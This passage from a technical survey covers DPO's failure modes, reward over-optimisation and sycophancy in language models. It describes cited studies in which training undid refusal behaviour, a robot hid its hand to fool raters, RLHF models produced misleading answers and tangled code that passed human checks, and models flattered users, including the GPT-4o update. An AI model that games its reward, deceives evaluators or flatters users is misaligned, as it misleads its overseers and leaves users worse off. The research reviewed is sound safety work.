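This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the score replaced by λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which researchers call the policy's *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses the policy gives more often than the reference model does, and negative for those it gives less often.

The formula holds in the toy case. Under the optimal policy at λ = 1, the implicit rewards of A and B are log(0.663/0.50) = 0.28 and log(0.239/0.49) = −0.72. They differ by 1, as do the proxy rewards of A and B.

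In its basic form, DPO never samples from the policy during training. It adjusts probabilities on a fixed list of pairs, which makes it cheaper and simpler than reinforcement learning. (Raychev and colleagues used a different version, in which a judge model kept labelling new stories, so their policies still had a separate judge to exploit.)

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a preferred and a rejected response both have a log-probability of −10 under the reference policy. After some training, the preferred response has fallen to −20 and the rejected response to −60. With λ = 0.1, the difference between their implicit rewards is 0.1 × (−10 + 50) = 4. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had stayed at −10 and the rejected one had fallen to −50.

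Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must have become more common. The loss contains no term for them. In the toy case, suppose the data include only comparisons between A and B, and people choose A 73% of the time. At λ = 1, the loss is lowest when A is 2.77 times as common as B. The optimal policy above meets this condition and gives the empty phrase C 10% of the time. A policy that gives A 2.9% of the time, B 1.1% and C 96% also does. Both policies have the same loss, but the first has a mean gold reward of 0.57 and the second has −0.93.

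A separate reward model fitted to the same data would not have been trained on C either. But it would still give C a score, which might be sensible if the network had learned from other prompts to recognise an empty answer. In DPO, C's only score is its probability under the policy.

The penalty weight λ helps less than the derivation suggests. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider data in which every response appears in only one pair, and a policy flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. The loss on a pair then keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so it has no finite optimum. Any policy that almost never gives the rejected responses is close to optimal, as long as it gives the preferred ones some probability, however small. A larger λ slows the policy's progress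 towards such a solution but doesn't change where it ends up.

These conditions are closer to ordinary practice than they sound, because many datasets have one label per pair and policies have billions of parameters. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) similarly conclude in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that, with one label per pair, the minimiser of the loss doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of λ.

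Trained policies still resemble the reference, largely because developers stop early. But the proof that DPO matches reinforcement learning assumes that training finds the best of all possible policies. Hu and colleagues proved that the two methods can give different policies when anything restricts the search, including early stopping. In a small simulation, they added the same penalty on large parameters to both objectives, and the two solutions moved further apart as the penalty grew. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) raises the related problem that a real network can express only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards. DPO then approximates the true reward with one from that limited set.

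One well-known variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. It minimises

(log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] − 1/(2λ))²,

which, as *Suan* (2026) notes, stops the gap from growing without limit. But this loss also depends only on the gap, so both responses can still become rarer together.

### Towards the words that distinguish a pair

To find out where the probability goes, Fisch and colleagues studied a *bag-of-words* model, which is simple enough to solve. It ignores word order and gives each word i in its vocabulary a weight θᵢ. The probability of a text y is proportional to exp(c(y) · θ), where c(y) counts how often each word occurs in y.

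Take a preferred and a rejected response, both n words long, and let Δ = c(y_w) − c(y_l) be the difference in their word counts. Each training step moves the weights in the direction of Δ. If all weights start at zero, then after t steps θ = τ(t)Δ, where τ keeps growing. Let ŷ be the text that repeats, n times, the word with the largest entry in Δ. In log form, their proposition is that

log π(y_w) − log π(ŷ) = τ(t) · k, with k = c(y_w) · Δ − n · max Δ.

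Since k can't be positive, the repeated word becomes more likely relative to the preferred response throughout training, unless the preferred response is just that word repeated.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "good", "clear", "vague" and "answer", and "good clear answer" is preferred to "good vague answer". Then Δ is +1 for "clear", −1 for "vague" and 0 for the others, and k = 1 − 3 = −2.

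| τ | Loss at λ = 1 | "good clear answer" | "good vague answer" | "clear clear clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.1% | 0.28% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 75% |

By the last row, the policy has a nearly perfect loss and mostly writes a phrase that contains the distinguishing word but no answer. The preferred response's probability rises slightly, then declines. This is consistent with a second proposition, which shows that when the two responses differ in more than one word, an upper bound on that probability falls at every step. The probability itself can rise until the bound forces it down.

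The damage happens fastest when the two responses are similar, because they then differ by only a few words. A developer who stops training early enough to protect such pairs may stop too soon for the rest. A real language model takes word order into account, so it need not end up repeating one word. But the example shows that a model can learn a shortcut that abandons the goal even when the label is correct, as it was here.

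### Bringing a reward model back

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is to train an explicit reward model after all and make the policy's implicit reward match it. For any two responses, the loss is

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − λ log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] + λ log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])².

They call this *reward model distillation*. The reward model gives finite scores, so the policy is trained towards a finite gap between the two responses in each pair. The pairs need no labels, and the developer can compute their scores once before training begins. If the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is exactly the KL-regularised optimum for that reward model.

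No real dataset has such coverage, and this loss also depends only on differences. A distilled policy trained only on A and B could still give C most of the time. A second version of the method therefore penalises the policy for making the reference policy's usual responses rare. To allow for reward model errors, it also uses several reward models and, for each batch of examples, matches the one closest to the policy's implicit reward.

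The researchers tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts. Their gold standard was a reward model trained on people's choices between such summaries. They built datasets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The gold model scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed, so data in which shorter summaries usually won were misleading. When the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, every version with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The version with five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, generally did best on these datasets.

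On ordinary data the benefit was small. In a test of helpfulness, a judge preferred the five-model version in 49.7% of cases and DPO in 46.9%. These experiments show that distillation works better with biased data, but they measure overall quality and don't directly show how much probability it keeps on the preferred responses. Distillation also brings back the risk that the reward model is wrong.

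### When "No" over "Never" leads to "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, the model was given a statement and had to say in one word whether it agreed. The researchers first trained three models to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

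| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and other spellings of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", and other spellings of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
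| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other spellings of "Sure" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to a different spelling of the preferred answer (with a lower-case letter or a leading space), which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

The explanation lies in how a language model assigns probabilities to words. It computes a vector from the text so far, and each word in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The larger the inner product of the two, the more probable the word. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Other words become more or less probable depending on how well their vectors line up with that difference.

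Here is an invented example of how this can favour "Yes". Suppose the first coordinate measures negation, and the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). A small step in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −5 and of "Yes" by +4, in units of the step size. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both, because "Never" is more negative than "No" and moving away from it means moving away from negation.

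Razin and colleagues then showed that the same thing can undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked a refusal as better than an answer. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, a reward model picked the winner. Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

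On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new prompts were similar. Most of the preference pairs taught the models to favour one refusal over another, but training shifted probability from both refusals to harmful answers. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so this was not the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

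The researchers propose removing pairs that are too similar. For each response, they add up the vectors that the model computes before each word. If s_w is the total for the preferred response and s_l the total for the rejected one, the pair's *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

s_w · s_l − s_w · s_w.

A high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. Across five subsets of a general preference dataset, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher scores, for every model tested. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

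With the safety data, the researchers used a version of the score that corrects for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised loss term, which directly raises the preferred response's probability, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. The filter has to discard most of the pairs, though. It still worked when they kept up to 15%, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

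### Quality still rises and then falls

Displacement concerns the probabilities of particular responses, not the overall quality of the policy's output. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied whether that overall quality gets worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, each at seven values of λ. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and took the models' win rate as the gold measure.

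With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. When a low λ let the policies move far, most performed best within the first quarter of the data and then declined. Overfitting to repeated examples can't explain this decline, because it began before the policies had finished one pass through the data.

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but weak evidence that the curve has a logarithmic term.

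Model size mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policies. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference at the same λ, and its performance began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. This may be because a larger policy in DPO is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models can withstand more optimisation.

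Since direct methods often learn to write longer answers, Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that corrects for length. Win rates still rose and then fell with distance from the reference model, so length is only one of the features that the policy can exploit. The corrected model did worse than ordinary DPO at small distances, and the correction may have made the later decline worse.

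The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

A fall in the preferred responses' probability is not a reliable warning either. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from it. The average implicit reward over samples from the reference is

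λ · E_π₀[log(π/π₀)] = −λ · KL(π₀‖π),

which is never positive. The preferred responses must then become less probable, in average log-probability, whenever the policy moves, even if it moves in a good direction. In the experiments, win rates first improved as this average fell and declined only later. Some displacement is thus a normal part of successful training.

### A failure that DPO reduced

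The strongest evidence in DPO's favour comes from a benchmark of advice in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026). The paper studies *goal displacement*, in which a reply offers warmth and reassurance in place of the help a user asked for. (This is not directly related to likelihood displacement.) For example, a frightened user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and lists steps such as applying for unemployment benefits, whereas a displaced one suggests taking time to process the news and talking to friends.

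Raters score a reply by imagining it without its purely supportive sentences. If little of substance remains, the reply counts as displaced. In 65 of the 230 scenarios, the user is distressed and also faces a hard constraint, such as a deadline, that rules out the obvious answer.

OLMo-2's developers released versions of the model from each stage of training, so Ariel and Laban could see at which stage the failure rate changed. The 7-billion-parameter model failed in 34 of these scenarios (52.3%) both after pretraining and after supervised training on example answers. After DPO, it failed in 9 (13.8%).

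These figures come from two judge models, whose averaged ratings of displacement agreed only moderately with those of independent human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.79 between the human raters). The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Still, it doesn't show that DPO reliably cures the problem. Fisch and colleagues name Llama 3 as another large project that used DPO, and Llama 3 8B failed in 53.8% of the same scenarios, according to human scores.

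The preference pairs probably explain the difference between OLMo-2 and the safety experiment. Most of the safety pairs set one refusal against another, so the choice between them carried almost no information about whether to refuse. A broad preference dataset is likely to contain many pairs in which one answer gives practical help and the other doesn't. Razin and colleagues' own data support this view. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low CHES scores. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers had high scores, and training on either kind lowered refusal rates.

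The studies also measure different things. Ariel and Laban assessed the answers a model writes, so OLMo-2's preferred training responses could have become rarer without contradicting their result, provided that other helpful answers replaced them. A released model also comes from a single stopping point, which its developers presumably chose because the model did well there. The decline that Rafailov and colleagues measured would appear only if training had gone on too long or λ had been too low.

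### Direct methods in 2026

Newer work still reports displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers in which DPO lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the lost probability shifting to outputs that already had high probability.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for why answers can still improve. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and measured how each token's probability changed. For most tokens, the log-probability changed by less than 2.5. But the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10, which alone would make the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. The policy might still write almost the same answer with a different word at that point.

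Their remedy penalises any change in the combined probability of the two responses. If the reference model gives 0.4 to a rejected response, 0.3 to a preferred one and 0.3 to everything else, the first two must still add up to about 0.7. The policy can then learn the preference only by moving probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. With this penalty, preferred responses kept roughly the same probability throughout DPO training. The paper reports relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers, and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

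For long responses, the method uses the average probability per token (a geometric mean) because the probability of the whole text is too sensitive to length. This keeps the typical token about as likely as before, but the total probability of the pair can still change.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still call displacement a critical issue and link it to pairs whose two responses the model finds about equally likely. They argue against discarding these pairs because even a close comparison contains some information. Their method, ComPO, uses ordinary direct training for the clear pairs. For the close ones, it makes small random changes to the model's last layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results to choose the direction of the update.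 A change that makes both responses less likely fails this check, though it can still lower the DPO loss. ComPO improved on existing direct methods across models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, including on win rates corrected for length.

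## What if people's judgements are themselves the flaw?

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could still reward the wrong outputs, because people often choose in a hurry and may not pick what they want or would endorse on reflection. Experiments that use a large "gold" reward model in place of people can't detect this problem, because a gold model trained on people's choices reproduces the errors in those choices.

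More labels don't correct a bias in people's judgements, and optimisation can amplify it. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these preferences perfectly scores the flattering answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of flattery by (0.6/0.4)^(1/λ). If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy flatters 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% of the time at λ = 0.1.

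### A hand in front of the camera

The project that produced the Pong agent also produced the best-known example of this second gap. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post accompanying the research paper, describes a robot that had to grasp objects while people judged it from video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

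Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Random answers favour neither clip, so they average out over many comparisons. But the robot hand exploited an error that any rater watching from that angle might make, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. Fresh comparisons during training, which Christiano and colleagues recommended after the Pong failure, would not have been enough either, because raters would have kept approving of the same illusion. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

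Human judgement is sometimes a better training signal than a game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained by a comparable method on the score. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

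### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Text can mislead evaluators too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this worse. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied the accuracy of reward models.)

In their first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and one fitted to general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated what evaluators did. Evaluators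 in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

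| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

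Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain this. Training had changed the outputs. The question-answering model had always invented evidence, but after training the evidence was more plausible and the arguments had fewer contradictions. The programming model's code became more tangled, with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the model's incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

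When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning alone does not make a model's errors more misleading; the reward must also allow misleading answers to score well.

### A flaw in the experiment

It is unclear whether an ordinary reward leaves that much room. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original code and found two serious problems in the passage task. The training code cut each passage so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward models did not receive the passage at all. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't tell when it had, persuasiveness was the main thing left to learn. In their own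 runs of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with the full passage available to both models, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the full passage made a large difference. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or on the way it answered.

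The critics had the resources to correct only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human study. The programming task had milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that many developers cut long inputs to save computing, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. The passage results are good evidence that people accept more wrong answers when training has rewarded only persuasion,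 but poor evidence that standard training has the same effect. The programming results are more convincing, though their reward imitated human checking and was not learned from preferences.

### Training a model to win an audience

Advertisers and campaigners do train for persuasion, and their audiences often can't check the facts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two open models of 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played the audience as 20 characters, who saw two messages and chose one. Training reinforced whichever message the majority preferred. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

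GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
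| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation is Qwen's rise on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The sales figures are much weaker, and Qwen's increase there amounts to about four extra messages in a test set of 1,024. Llama's social media posts became less misleading even though the audience liked them more, so more approval doesn't always mean more misleading content. But misleading content rose in the other five cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

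El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time. This supports using simulated shoppers to predict what people will choose, but it is not evidence of how a real audience would react to the political messages or news posts.

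### How often people prefer flattery

Flattery is harder to deal with than a hidden error, because people may like it even when they could check the facts. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

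To see whether labellers had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the labeller's choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

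Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted labellers' preferences. Labellers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can amplify an effect of that size. By the formula at the start of this section, a 56% preference becomes 92% in the optimal policy at λ = 0.1.

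Sharma and colleagues then compared flattering replies with truthful ones, using 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One reply corrects the user, another also explains why the user is wrong, and a third agrees. To make the third reply convincing, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the flattering reply to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Part of this may be a preference for detail, since the bare correction gave no reasons. The explained correction usually beat the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still won 45% of the time. (Difficulty here means how likely Claude 2 thought the claim was to be true. A few of the hardest claims are debatable, such as that learning music boosts thinking.)

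People showed a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the explained correction and the flattering reply for each misconception. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions and had nothing to gain from being told they were right. Users who rate replies to their own misconceptions do have a stake in being told they are right, so their ratings may be even less reliable.

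### What optimisation does with that preference

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. With best-of-n sampling from up to 32 responses, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on people's work depended more on whether they said they liked it.

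For comparison, the researchers used the same reward model but added a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-n with this version consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The ordinary version must therefore have scored better answers below more sycophantic ones.

In a harder test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 of its responses to each misconception, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always prefers the truth, the figure was about 25%, presumably because no truthful response was available in those cases. The reward model thus picked a truthful response for only about a third of the misconceptions that had one. Selection still reduced sycophancy overall, so the reward model favoured the truth,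 but too weakly to pick it reliably.

Two papers from November 2026 attribute less of models' sycophancy to people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tracked open models through training and found that sycophancy was largely established by the end of pretraining and supervised training on example answers. Preference training often made little or no difference. For every model studied, the four most sycophantic datasets were sets of example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

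Sharma and colleagues had also seen sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which makes the newer findings credible. Those findings weaken the claim that preference labels are the main source of sycophancy in released models. But human approval can enter through the training examples too, because developers include answers that somebody thought were good, and some come from models that have already had preference training. Results from fixed datasets also don't show what happens when a company trains on its own users' reactions.

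### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did this with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. An update to its GPT-4o model, completed on 25 April 2025, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second and more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

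A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have such a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 lower than a frank one, and user ratings score it 2 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 higher. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the share of flattering answers under the optimal policy rises from 2% to 88%.

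OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn users' approval will probably do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward signal.

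The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain models early. In its first account, it had already promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

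Companies seldom describe their reward signals, so these accounts are valuable, but they contain no measurements. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effect of the other changes.

### Advice that people rate highly

A controlled experiment can measure how much users like flattery and how it affects them, which OpenAI's accounts leave out. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 leading models with people. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. From a Reddit forum, the researchers selected only posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the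 wrong, so the human rate was zero, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts described to them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or disapproving. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those with the disapproving one. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

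Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. They rated replies lower when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written them, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much.

A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to favour endorsement, although Cheng and colleagues did not train one. Their participants were all in the United States, and the researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later repaired a friendship. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery, though a reward model would learn much the same thing from either.

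### Are users' preferences not the goal?

If people rate these answers higher, trust them more and want to come back, it is fair to ask what entitles anyone else to call them worse. A developer who overrides its users' ratings may be imposing its own taste. Cheng and colleagues' human baseline is open to the same objection, since a Reddit forum's verdict reflects its users' norms.

The best reply appeals to the users' own aims. People rating the robot wanted it to grasp the object, and a view from the side would have changed their minds. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they earned less when a wrong answer convinced them. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants valued the sycophantic chatbot for qualities it didn't have, describing it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People usually ask for advice to get a view that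 might challenge their own, and Cheng and colleagues argue that uncritical praise presented as a neutral opinion can leave them worse off than no advice. In all these cases the approval depends on a false belief, so a developer can discount it without deciding what people ought to want.

This reply doesn't cover someone who knows that an answer is only meant to comfort and wants it anyway. That person's rating is good evidence of what they want, at least for the moment. To call the rating flawed, a developer would need to show that the comfort conflicts with something the person cares about more, such as keeping a friend. OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in an attempt to capture such conflicts. But satisfaction is still a form of approval. If a chatbot convinces a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may remain satisfied with that advice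 for years.

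## Which remedies work, and how far?

No known remedy prevents over-optimisation in general, because each one targets a particular cause. Retraining a judge on empty openers teaches it to reject openers of that kind, and a KL penalty mostly has the same effect as stopping training earlier. More ambitious methods make the score harder to exploit or limit how far the policy can rely on it. Nearly all tests of these methods use a large reward model or a judge model in place of people, so the results are poor evidence about errors in human judgement.

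### Several reward models instead of one

A reward model's mistakes depend partly on chance, such as the random numbers in its last layer when training begins. If five models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. An invented example shows how they differ:

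| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty phrase that fools one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Empty phrase that fools all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With averaging, the empty phrase scores higher than the full answer even when only one of the five models overrates the phrase. The full answer scores higher under the two cautious rules in that case, but no rule helps when all five models overrate the phrase.

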